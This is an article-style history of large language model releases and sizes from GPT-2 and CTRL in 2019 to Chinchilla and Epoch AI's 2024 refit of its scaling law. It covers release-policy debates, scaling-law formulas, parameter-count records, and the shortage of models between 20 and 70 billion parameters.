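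Salesforce published CTRL at full size from the start. Keskar and colleagues first argue that openness and replicability are central to science and favour releasing complete results. They accept that research can also lead to harm, but doubt that researchers can prevent this with a self-imposed moratorium. They cite David Kaiser and Jonathan Moreno's 2012 article, *Self-censorship is not enough*, as historical evidence that such moratoria have been inadequate, and say they chose a different course.

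Salesforce took precautions other than restricting access to CTRL. Before the release, the team considered how people might misuse the model but did not try to estimate how likely each misuse was. It asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release plan and consulted outside members of Salesforce's ethics council. Salesforce published the model with a code of conduct, questions for users to consider, and an email address where they could explain how they were using it.

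Solaiman and colleagues describe the decision to publish CTRL as one of the first trials of processes from the Partnership's project on publication norms. OpenAI had been working on the same project since June. Both companies had consulted the Partnership, but OpenAI was still withholding a model when Salesforce published a slightly larger one. Salesforce did not publish the reviewers' advice, so it is unclear whether they favoured immediate release or only suggested ways to make release safer.

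The precautions were weaker than OpenAI's agreements with its research partners. Keskar and colleagues acknowledge that the code of conduct has no legal force and describe it as a way to encourage reflection. It might influence a well-meaning programmer, but a spammer would be unlikely to tell Salesforce about the spam. The team also planned to monitor how people used CTRL, but it could not take the weights back if it saw something alarming. However, any researcher could examine CTRL, while OpenAI's agreements reached only four organisations.

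Control codes also made the question of misuse harder. OpenAI reasoned that having to sort through output would slow down someone who wanted fake reviews, but a code for reviews with a chosen star rating removes some of that sorting. Solaiman and colleagues list CTRL as an example of more controllable generation and note that its codes make it easier to produce text that is convincing in a given setting, such as a news story or review. Salesforce saw greater control mainly as a benefit to users.

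Salesforce also argued that researchers need access to such models to guard against them, as in computer security, and hoped that CTRL would advance the detection of generated text. The paper reports no test of a detector. Like the Brown students, Salesforce thought it reasonable to expect that its release would help defenders, and it published before anyone had measured whether CTRL did.

Neither the CTRL paper nor Salesforce's announcement gives beating OpenAI as a reason for the timing. The prominent size claim shows that Salesforce valued being first to release a model that large, which was still possible because OpenAI had delayed releasing the full GPT-2. But Salesforce would have made the same claim if it had simply finished the model in September and noticed that it was the largest available.

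### OpenAI releases the full GPT-2

OpenAI released the weights of the 1.5B model on 5 November, nearly nine months after announcing it, together with the results of its own and its partners' research. The most direct evidence for the decision was a survey by the Cornell researchers, in which people rated the credibility of generated news stories out of 10.

| GPT-2 version | Credibility score |
|---|---|
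| 355M | 6.07 |
| 774M | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 |

OpenAI wrote that the small difference in score between the two largest models made it more inclined to release the largest. The score, which combined ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability, rose by 0.19 points between them, less than a third of the 0.65-point gain from the 355M model to the 774M model. Solaiman and colleagues report that many readers noticed inaccuracies but explained them away if the story seemed plausible, which helps to explain why the scores differed so little. They also note that the largest model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories and less in its average ones, which matters because a propagandist with time to select stories would use only the best.

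Comparing each model only with the previous release has a weakness as a general method, because a developer that releases models in small enough steps may find each step harmless even if the steps add up to a large change. From 355M to 1.5B, the credibility score rose by 0.84 points. But in November OpenAI was asking only whether releasing the last model would add much to what people could already do with the 774M version, so the smaller difference between those two models was the right one to use.

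OpenAI's best detector was about 95 percent accurate on text from the full model, which OpenAI considered too low for a detector working alone. The test used long passages of 510 tokens. Solaiman and colleagues found that accuracy passed 90 percent only at about 70 English words, so short posts would be harder to catch. They also found that a detector trained on a large model's output worked well on text from smaller models, but one trained on a small model's output did worse on text from larger ones. Releasing the smallest GPT-2 first could therefore do only a little to prepare researchers to detect text from the largest. The samples from all four sizes that OpenAI had published in May were more useful for that.

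OpenAI said it released the full weights partly to make generated text easier to detect. The Brown students had made a similar argument in August. Published samples are enough to train a detector, but anyone with the weights can generate new samples using whatever settings a misuser might choose. This was useful because the accuracy of OpenAI's detector varied greatly with the method of choosing each token. OpenAI also published the detector, while acknowledging that people could study it to learn how to evade it.

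OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had written code to do so. Its monitoring could not rule out work by criminal groups or governments, and Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models. By November, OpenGPT-2 had been available for more than ten weeks, so the lack of visible misuse was not simply because no model this size was available. But ten weeks is a short time to build a spam operation, and OpenAI did not say that it had specifically tracked the use of OpenGPT-2 or CTRL.

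Solaiman and colleagues also compared the two largest GPT-2 models for bias, reviewing at least 100 outputs for each prompt. They found no statistically significant difference on gender, race or religion. With two samples of about 100, a difference between rates near 50% has to reach about 14 percentage points to be significant, so the comparison would miss many real differences. The result fits the other evidence that the last increase in size changed little, but adds only modestly to it.

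### Whether rivals forced the release

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, when several models of comparable or greater size were already public. The timing suggests that rivals forced the release, but OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its original plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It acknowledged that others had released larger language models since August but did not name them. They included CTRL and Google's T5, a far larger model released in October. OpenAI might have said the same thing if it had given in to pressure, so its earlier statements are better evidence of its reasons.

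On 20 August, before OpenGPT-2 or CTRL was public, OpenAI wrote that it planned to release the full model "in a few months", and it did so eleven weeks later. If the Brown students had forced the release, OpenAI would probably have published soon after 22 August, when withholding the model lost most of its effect. Instead, it waited until November and used the time to collect further results from its partners. The other releases therefore did not create the plan, and there is no evidence that they brought it forward.

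OpenAI's word "original" is a slight overstatement, however. In February it had promised only to discuss its decision again after six months, and had set no schedule for the full model. The plan it followed became public in August, by which time NVIDIA had announced its 8.3-billion-parameter model and OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI had said in May that other developers' abilities informed its decisions. Those abilities may well have influenced the August plan too, though the models released after it could not have.

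Solaiman and colleagues also write in the November report that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results without OpenAI's help. They attribute this to OpenAI's own description of GPT-2 and its release of smaller versions, not to any competitor. But OpenGPT-2 was the clearest proof that other people could replicate the results, and the successful replications made withholding the model less useful, whether or not they changed the release date.

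These models may also have taken away OpenAI's option of keeping GPT-2 private. In August OpenAI had said that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774M model, could change its plan. But after OpenGPT-2 appeared, anyone could download a near-equivalent even if a worrying result led OpenAI to withhold its own model. The evidence was mostly reassuring, so OpenAI never had to make that choice, and it is unknown what it would have done after a bad result.

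The Grover team lifted its restriction on Grover-Mega on 17 September, opening the model to everyone, partly because of other developers' releases. In the notes to its code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the team says that several months had passed since its paper and others had publicly released several large language models, so it saw "little harm" in a full release. It also thought the model was of little use to anyone outside the field, since it was expensive to run and a free demonstration was already online. The team did not claim a record or mention wanting to keep up with other developers.

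## From 11 billion to over a trillion parameters, October 2019 to April 2022

Google's T5, released in October 2019, had 11 billion parameters, about seven times as many as the full GPT-2. By April 2022, Google had trained PaLM, a dense model almost fifty times the size of T5, and several developers had announced mixture-of-experts models with more than 1.5 trillion total parameters. The table lists the main models of the period and two that followed within months of PaLM.

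| Date | Model and developer | Parameters | Size claim, or place among rivals | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | T5, Google | 11 billion | Passed Megatron-LM (8.3 billion) | Weights |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG, Microsoft | 17 billion | Claimed as the largest transformer for generating language | Private demonstrations, training software |
| May 2020 | GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 billion | Claimed as ten times any earlier "non-sparse" language model | Paper, then a service |
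| January 2021 | Switch-C, Google | 1,571 billion total, about 1.5 billion active | Claimed as an increase in the scale of language models | Paper and code, later weights |
| June 2021 | Wu Dao 2.0, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1,750 billion total | Claimed as the world's largest, ten times GPT-3 | Announcement |
| August 2021 | Jurassic-1, AI21 Labs | 178 billion | Claimed as the largest offered to developers for general use | Service |
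| October 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | Claimed as the largest "monolithic" model, three times GPT-3 | Announcement, then a paper |
| December 2021 | Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | Smaller than Megatron-Turing NLG | Paper |
| April 2022 | PaLM, Google | 540 billion | Passed Megatron-Turing NLG | Paper, a service in 2023 |
| May 2022 | OPT-175B, Meta | 175 billion | Matched GPT-3 | Weights, for researchers on request |
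| July 2022 | BLOOM, BigScience | 176 billion | Claimed as the largest open multilingual model | Weights |

None of the dense models between T5 and OPT-175B in this table came with public weights, so outsiders had to trust the developers' figures. Journalists also misranked them. VentureBeat reported that Turing-NLG was twice the size of NVIDIA's Megatron, which it called "now the second biggest Transformer model", but T5 was larger than Megatron and had been out for four months.

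### Scaling laws

Developers had a reason to build larger models that did not depend on their rivals. In January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper, Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported how prediction error changed across models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They measured error as loss, a number that is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. With ample data, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N, not counting the token and position tables:

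L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

With an ample model, it depended on the number of training tokens D:

L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the loss by about 16 percent, and ten times as much text cut it by about 20 percent, but larger models also learned more from each token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to train a large model and stop early, while its loss was still about 10 percent above its eventual level. To reach the same loss as a smaller model trained to within 2 percent of its own eventual level, this approach needed 2.7 times as many parameters but 65 percent less compute.

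The 2020 paper "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" estimated that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, and the amount of training text as C^0.27. By this estimate, a laboratory with ten times as much compute should make its model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. The paper said that "big models may be more important than big data". DeepMind researchers revised this advice in 2022.

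OpenAI followed this advice with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write that because of Kaplan's analysis they trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual. They trained eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, to see whether the trend continued. The loss stayed close to the predicted curve as compute grew by another factor of 100.

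GPT-3's developers also tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains solved examples of a task and the model's parameters do not change. As models got larger, accuracy rose faster with examples than without them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that one participant at a workshop on GPT-3 thought the growth of ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", and that several others expected it to continue in much larger models.

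Kaplan's formula also gives a rough estimate of how large a model developers had reason to build. It puts the best size at 1.3 billion × C^0.73 parameters, where C is training compute in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations each). GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, or 3,650 petaflop/s-days, for which the best size is about 520 billion parameters. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (Smith, Patwary and colleagues, 2022) reports training on 270 billion tokens. That took about 9,900 petaflop/s-days, for which the best size is about 1.1 trillion. Both results are somewhat high because the formula assumes smaller training batches than these developers used. Still, a laboratory that believed the formula and had OpenAI's budget would have wanted a model well above GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, even without rivals.

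However, this meant applying a formula to models hundreds of times larger than any that Kaplan and colleagues had tested. They had no theory to explain the formula, and they expected it to fail at some point. Their recipe adds training text so slowly as models grow that it eventually predicts a lower loss than that much text can support. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of about ten. Training Megatron-Turing NLG took almost exactly 10,000 petaflop/s-days.

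### Objections to ever larger models

Before GPT-3 appeared, some researchers doubted the value of making models larger. Turing-NLG had twice as many parameters as Megatron but scored only 1.5 percentage points higher on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage. Critics concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues quoted these critics in their GPT-3 paper and replied that GPT-3 scored 76 percent on the same test, 8 points above Turing-NLG.

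Their other results complicate this reply. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 86 percent, and a version with only 2.7 billion parameters also beat Turing-NLG's published score. The examples showed the model that the answer had to be a single word, so much of the improvement came from how the test was posed. However, examples helped only the larger models and made the smallest one worse.

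Later models gave both sides some support. Smith and colleagues compared Megatron-Turing NLG with GPT-3, which had a third of its parameters, and with Gopher.

| Test | GPT-3, 175 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | Megatron-Turing NLG, 530 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage, no examples | 76.2% | 74.5% | 76.6% |
| Last word of a passage, with examples | 86.4% | | 87.2% |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text, no examples | 60.5% | | 78.2% |
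| Yes-or-no questions about a text, with examples | 77.5% | | 84.8% |

Tripling the size added less than one point on the last-word test, and Gopher scored below GPT-3. The largest model did much better on the yes-or-no questions. The models were also trained on different text, so size may not account for all of the difference.

In March 2021, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose subtitle asks whether language models can be too big. They objected to size as a goal because of its expense and harms, not because it had stopped working. Training large models uses a lot of energy and money, and the people most exposed to climate change are often the least likely to benefit from the models. The training text is too vast to document, and it over-represents the views of people who write most online. Readers also tend to assume that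 a program that writes fluently understands what it writes. Bender and her co-authors wanted developers to weigh these problems before starting and to put more effort into carefully chosen, documented data.

Part of this criticism applies to small models too. A small model trained on the same web pages would learn many of the same prejudices, and Solaiman and colleagues had found no significant difference in bias between the two largest versions of GPT-2. But model size and training data are hard to separate in practice, because developers of larger models generally looked for more text, and carefully checked text is scarce.

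Developers addressed some of the points in their own work. In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) accepted that dense models require an enormous amount of computation, and offered a design that adds parameters with little extra computation. Smith and colleagues studied their model's social biases and discarded about 80 percent of the web text they had extracted. But their filter kept pages that resembled Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit, so it selected for a style of writing and did little to change whose views the text contained. Neither group discussed Bender and Gebru's question of whether a model of that size was worth building.

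### Records in narrower categories

As more developers trained large models, they claimed records in narrower categories. OpenAI compared GPT-3 only with "non-sparse" models, which excludes mixtures of experts. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) called GPT-3 "the largest known dense language model", which also limited the claim to known models. By October 2021, a developer needed to pass at least the 1.75 trillion parameters of Wu Dao 2.0 to be first by total parameters. Microsoft and NVIDIA instead claimed the largest "monolithic" model. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that others had trained sparse models with more parameters, but they exclude those models because it was unclear whether they used their parameters as effectively.

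Baidu's dialogue model PLATO-XL had 11 billion parameters, no more than T5 had two years earlier. Bao, He and colleagues (2021), in *PLATO-XL*, list much larger general models, including Jurassic-1, Gopher and PaLM, and name Google's LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, as the largest dialogue model in English. They claim that PLATO-XL is the largest only among pre-trained dialogue models in Chinese. The next largest of these that they describe had 2.8 billion parameters, which supports the claim.

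Baidu trained English and Chinese versions of PLATO-XL with the same design. It released the English version for download, but not the Chinese version, which was the only one of the two to hold a record. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) notes that the Chinese versions in the PLATO series were not open source.

Bao and colleagues also had reason to doubt that size mattered in their field. Human judges had preferred a version of the English chatbot Blender with 2.7 billion parameters to one with 9.4 billion. In Baidu's test, judges rated from 0 to 2 how well Chinese models' replies fitted the conversation. A model with 2.8 billion parameters scored 1.20, while Baidu's earlier PLATO-2, with only 336 million, scored 1.88. PLATO-XL scored 1.95. Bao and colleagues concluded that size helps when the training suits the task, and their results support that better than the view that larger models are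 simply better.

### Why total parameters do not rank Switch or Wu Dao above GPT-3

By total parameters, Switch-C was nine times the size of GPT-3. Its published design shows where they were. The network has 15 layers that read the input and 15 that write the output, and each layer has 2,048 experts. An expert consists of two tables of 2,080 × 6,144 parameters, about 25.6 million in all. The experts alone therefore account for

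30 × 2,048 × 25.6 million ≈ 1,570 billion parameters,

which is almost the whole model. The router sends each token to just one expert per layer. The experts in use, together with the attention steps, come to about 1.5 billion parameters across both halves of the network, roughly as many as GPT-2. GPT-3 uses all of its 175 billion parameters on every token, so it does over a hundred times as much computation per token.

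Fedus and colleagues support the same point with figures comparing Google's own models. They report prediction quality as a negative number, where values closer to zero are better.

| Model | Total parameters | Operations per passage | Prediction quality after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL, dense | 11 billion | 6.3 trillion | −1.095 |
| Switch-XXL | 395 billion | 6.3 trillion | −1.008 |
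| Switch-C | 1,571 billion | 0.89 trillion | −1.043 |

Switch-C predicted text better than T5-XXL with a seventh of the computation, so its extra parameters were useful. But Switch-XXL, with a quarter of Switch-C's parameters and seven times its computation, did better still, so the model with the most parameters was not the best of the three at predicting text. Switch-XXL also scored higher than Switch-C on a test of answering questions about a text, 89.6 against 87.7. Fedus and colleagues write that the relation between total parameters, computation and quality after further training is poorly understood.

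Wu Dao 2.0 was also a mixture of experts. It had 11 percent more parameters than Switch-C, but adding experts increases the parameter count with little extra computation, so the difference is not very informative. Comparing its size with GPT-3's is even less informative, because GPT-3 was not a mixture of experts.

The Switch paper is nevertheless the clearest case in this period of developers pursuing parameters for their own sake. Fedus and colleagues say their guiding design principle was to maximise the parameter count in a simple and efficient way. Kaplan and colleagues had studied size, data and compute, and Fedus and colleagues had a further scientific question, whether adding parameters would help when computation per token stayed the same. They compared Switch mainly with Google's own models.

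### Margins of two percent

Scaling laws can explain why a laboratory wanted a model several times larger than the last one, but not why Jurassic-1 had 178 billion parameters when GPT-3 had 175 billion, or why PaLM had 540 billion when Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. These margins, 1.7 and 1.9 percent, are too small for an engineer to have chosen them for the sake of quality. By Kaplan's formula, each would lower the loss by about 0.14 percent, which is less than 0.003 at the loss of 1.85 that Megatron-Turing NLG reached. Kaplan and colleagues found that repeated training runs of the same small model differed in loss by about 0.05, and that the variation was roughly the same for larger models. They also calculated that a model anywhere from 0.6 to 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20 percent more compute to reach the same loss.

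Jurassic-1's lead of 3 billion parameters over GPT-3 may have been deliberate, or it may have come from ordinary design choices. It is equal to less than two of GPT-3's 96 layers. It could also have come from a larger vocabulary, as CTRL's lead over GPT-2 did. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, going from 50,257 tokens to 250,000 would add almost 2.5 billion parameters. AI21 had compared its models with OpenAI's before, measuring the size of its 2019 text generator against GPT-2's. Matching GPT-3's size would also make sense for a company selling a competing service, since customers could compare the two directly. AI21 used the small lead to claim a record, but that doesn't show it chose the size for that purpose.

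The size of Megatron-Turing NLG fits the hardware used to train it. The model has 105 layers and a width of 20,480. If its inner width is four times its width, as in GPT-3, each layer has about 5 billion parameters, for a total of 528 billion across the layers. Smith and colleagues divided each layer among the 8 GPUs of one server and spread the layers over a chain of 35 servers, with exactly three layers on each. With 36 servers, the model would have had 108 layers and about 545 billion parameters, more than PaLM. Brown and colleagues also write that they chose GPT-3's exact dimensions for efficient computation and an even load across GPUs.

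The layout explains the exact total of 530 billion parameters, but not why the model was so large, since Microsoft and NVIDIA could have used a much shorter chain. Smith and colleagues give the improvements seen in larger models as their reason for building one this big, and say their work "continues the trend" of scaling. They chart model sizes over time and discuss what developers would need to "sustain the seemingly exponential growth" in parameters, which treats that growth as worth continuing. They don't say that they aimed to beat a particular model. Like Megatron-LM in 2019, the project also advertised NVIDIA's GPUs, and this time Microsoft, which rents them out, stood to gain too.

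Google had its own system to demonstrate. Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, introduced Pathways in October 2021 as a way to train a single model for thousands or millions of tasks, AIwire (2022) reports. In March 2022, Google described the Pathways software for training across many groups of its chips, and PaLM followed about two weeks later. Synced's *Google Trains a 540B Parameter Language Model With Pathways, Achieving ‘Breakthrough Performance’* (2022) presents PaLM as a test of Pathways. Google had therefore planned a very large model for some time, and probably didn't start PaLM in response to a rival's announcement.

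Google certainly knew the size of Megatron-Turing NLG, the model PaLM had passed. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, name it among PaLM's predecessors and put "540 Billion Parameters" in their title. It is unknown whether the earlier model's size influenced the choice of PaLM's. If Google mainly wanted to have the largest model, it used far more computation than it needed to. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such models, lists 780 billion training tokens for PaLM, which works out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times as many as for Megatron-Turing NLG. Almost all of that increase came from training on more text rather than from adding parameters.

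Meta's OPT-175B and BLOOM, from the international research collaboration BigScience, also ended up almost the same size, although neither developer was trying to set a record. Both wanted to give researchers access to a model like GPT-3, and being close to GPT-3's size made their models useful substitutes. BLOOM's extra billion parameters didn't matter for that purpose.

### The shortage of models between 20 and 70 billion parameters

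Individual documents seldom show why a developer chose a particular model size, but a pattern may appear across many models. For *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues collected the parameter counts of 238 notable machine learning systems from the 1950s to 2022. They included a model if it had more than 1,000 citations, was recognised as historically important, set a record on a relevant test or was used in an important product. They counted only the largest model from each paper.

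From 1952 to 2018, model size doubled about every 40 months. From 2018 to 2022, it doubled about every 4 months if all the models belong to one trend. But Villalobos and colleagues thought two groups might describe the later period better. Models below 20 billion parameters doubled in size about every 8 months, while those above 70 billion showed no clear growth. Almost no models fell between the two groups, a gap that the software researcher Derek Jones had noticed first.

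They used simulations to test whether the gap could be due to chance. They assumed that model size follows an exponential trend with random variation, and fitted the growth rate and the amount of variation to the data. They then drew 238 artificial models with the same dates as the real ones and measured the widest gap between two groups of at least ten models. After repeating this 10,000 times, they estimated the probability of a gap as wide as the real one at about 1 in 100,000. This can only be a rough extrapolation, because 10,000 repetitions are too few to measure such a small probability directly.

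Only 71 of the systems were language models, and 12 of those were above the gap. A simulation of language models alone gave a probability of 2 percent, which is still low but much less striking. For the mixed group of other systems, the probability was 23 percent, so chance could easily explain a gap there. All these results depend on the assumed trend, and a single growth rate probably fits the data poorly, since the study found that growth accelerated in 2018.

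Some models did fall in the gap. Anthropic had trained a 52-billion-parameter model that didn't meet the criteria for inclusion, and the PaLM paper included a 62-billion-parameter version that didn't count because it wasn't the paper's largest model. The gap had also narrowed, from a factor of ten after GPT-3 to about 3.5 by 2022. Villalobos and colleagues were still surprised that so few papers had a largest model in that range.

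They favoured two explanations. One is the difficulty of dividing a model among many chips. A single server could train a model of up to about 20 billion parameters. Smith and colleagues' figure of 20 bytes per parameter during training supports this. At that rate, a 20-billion-parameter model needs 400 gigabytes, and eight of their GPUs have 640, part of which must hold intermediate results. A larger model has to be split across servers, which takes considerable engineering work and relies on a slower network. Once a team has done this work, going from 40 to 60 billion parameters is relatively easy, so it makes little sense to stop just above the threshold.

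Villalobos and colleagues were confident that the threshold exists but unsure whether crossing it costs enough to explain the gap. No practitioner they wrote to had named it as a major factor in choosing a model's size. EleutherAI did give a related reason for stopping at 20 billion parameters, that a model of that size can still run on one GPU after training. But Meta also wanted its model to be widely accessible, and OPT-175B needed 16 GPUs.

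The other explanation is that developers were trying to outdo GPT-3. It was ten times larger than any earlier dense language model, and a 40-billion-parameter model of the usual design would probably have generated worse text. Developers needed either a larger model or a new idea to beat it. Consistent with this explanation, most of the models above the gap were notable for record results in generating English or Chinese, while those below it more often introduced new methods, served other languages or came from independent groups.

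Villalobos and colleagues considered this the best-supported explanation but doubted that it accounted for the whole gap. The explanation predicts a gap after every large jump in size, but none appeared after Word2vec, an earlier language system that was also ten times larger than its predecessors. They suggested that GPT-3 may have been different because training had become so expensive and researchers had come to trust scaling laws. They also admitted that they classified the models' achievements subjectively, after glancing at the papers' abstracts.

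Part of the gap may also reflect which models became notable rather than which ones developers trained. A model could enter the dataset by setting a record score, so a 40-billion-parameter model that failed to beat GPT-3 might have been left out. Villalobos and colleagues looked for missing models and found few, but companies had little reason to publish a model that was expensive and second best.

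They rejected two other explanations. Jones had suggested that specially built computers become more cost-effective than ordinary rented ones at about 50 billion parameters, but developers on both sides of the gap mostly used chips that anyone could rent. Differences in wealth between laboratories weren't enough to explain the gap either, because Google and Microsoft published models both above and below it but skipped the range in the middle.

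Even if rivalry produced the gap, the study doesn't show that developers competed for the highest parameter count. They may have wanted the best results and believed, because of scaling laws, that a larger model was the surest way to get them. This would explain why most models above the gap were larger than GPT-3 but successive models didn't keep growing. Gopher, for example, came out two months after a model almost twice its size. Villalobos and colleagues expect similar effects whenever a well-funded developer suddenly builds a much larger model. Poorer groups would give up on the same tasks, and richer ones would have to spend more to stay competitive.

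## Why the largest models were undertrained, and why sizes stopped being published, 2022 to 2024

In March 2022, shortly before Google announced PaLM, its sister company DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022), which reported that the largest language models had far too many parameters for the compute used to train them. The researchers trained a new model, Chinchilla, with about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and used more than four times as much text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, and several of its main competitors have also stopped publishing the sizes of their leading models.

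### Chinchilla and Gopher

The table compares Chinchilla with three of the models it outperformed. Compute comes from the short formula in the first section.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
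| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The formula gives Chinchilla 17 percent more compute than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues count operations differently. They put Gopher at 5.76 × 10²³ operations and treat the two models as equal in compute.

Between GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG, developers tripled the size of their models without training them on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trace this to Kaplan's scaling laws and to the example of GPT-3, whose 300 billion training tokens became the usual amount. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, which was still only 1.4 per parameter.

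On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, against 60.0 percent for Gopher and 43.9 percent for GPT-3. It did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. Forecasters had expected the best model to reach only 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla was only slightly better than Megatron-Turing NLG at predicting the last word of a passage, with 77.4 percent correct against 76.6 percent, and it scored 0.2 points lower on one test of common sense. But it had less than a seventh as many parameters and had used about a third less compute.

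The comparison with Gopher did not isolate the effects of model size and amount of training text, because DeepMind had also changed the method of adjusting the parameters, the vocabulary and the mixture of training text. Chinchilla was trained on more text, which was more likely to include some of the test material, so Hoffmann and colleagues gave less weight to the tests where this seemed a serious risk. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale, but their case for smaller models also relied on several hundred smaller runs, which they had used to choose Chinchilla's size in advance.

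### Three estimates of the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They applied three methods to the results to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute.

In one method, the researchers trained models of each size four times, with the longest run 16 times the length of the shortest. From the training curves, they could find which run had the lowest loss for any amount of compute and how large that model was.

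In another method, they set nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each one, adjusting the amount of text to stay within the budget. A model that is too small for its budget cannot make full use of the text, while one that is too large is trained on too little of it. As size increases, the loss therefore falls and then rises, and the best size for that budget is at the lowest point.

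They also fitted a formula to all the results, with N for parameters and D for training tokens:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict text with certainty. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training text. Once the five constants are known, calculus gives the best split between parameters and text for any compute budget.

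According to the training curves, the best size grows with compute C as C^0.50. The fixed budgets gave C^0.49 and the formula C^0.46. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated C^0.73. The difference becomes large as compute grows:

| Increase in compute | Kaplan: size | Kaplan: text | Chinchilla: size and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
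| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Under Kaplan's rule, the number of tokens per parameter falls by almost two thirds with each tenfold increase in compute, while under Chinchilla's it stays at about 20. By Chinchilla's standard, a model of 520 billion parameters needs 11 trillion tokens, about 40 times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG was trained on. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model was unlikely to be the best choice with less than about 10²⁶ operations available, roughly 200 times the compute used for Gopher. Their estimates apply to dense models, so they don't directly cover mixtures of experts such as Switch-C.

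### Why Kaplan's rule gave a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually towards the planned end of training, which lets the model settle at a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues planned all their runs for the same length and used the loss partway through to judge what shorter training could achieve. At that point the learning rate was still high, so the loss was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop there.

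Short training runs therefore looked less effective than they were. At low compute, this made larger models look worse, because they can process only a little text on a small budget. At high compute, the runs were closer to their full length, so the distortion shrank. As a result, the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did.

Kaplan and colleagues also used smaller models, many with fewer than 100 million parameters, while most models in the DeepMind study had more than 500 million. Hoffmann and colleagues found signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute, which would not show up in experiments on small models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise blames Kaplan's reliance on the early part of training runs.

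Kaplan also left the token and position embedding tables out of the parameter count, which probably contributed. From the smallest GPT-2 to the largest, the full count grows about 12.5-fold, but the count without the tables grows about 17-fold, so a rule based on the count without them will show size growing faster.

Hoffmann and colleagues did not settle how much each cause mattered, but they tested the two rules directly by training a model of each recommended size with 10²¹ operations. The model sized by their rule did clearly better than the one sized by Kaplan's.

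### Epoch AI's correction

The formula's results had never quite matched those of DeepMind's other two methods. It put the best size for Gopher's compute at 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) calculated that the formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on only 20 per parameter.

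The Epoch AI team reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in the DeepMind paper. Each dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. The team then refitted the same formula to the reconstructed data.

| Constant | DeepMind | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406 | 482 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |

Epoch AI's constants give a best size of about 72 billion parameters for Gopher's compute, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter.

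The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. The program adjusts the constants to reduce the error and stops when further steps reduce it too little. DeepMind's researchers had averaged the error over all the runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. One of the lead researchers confirmed this. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which shifts the term for text by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

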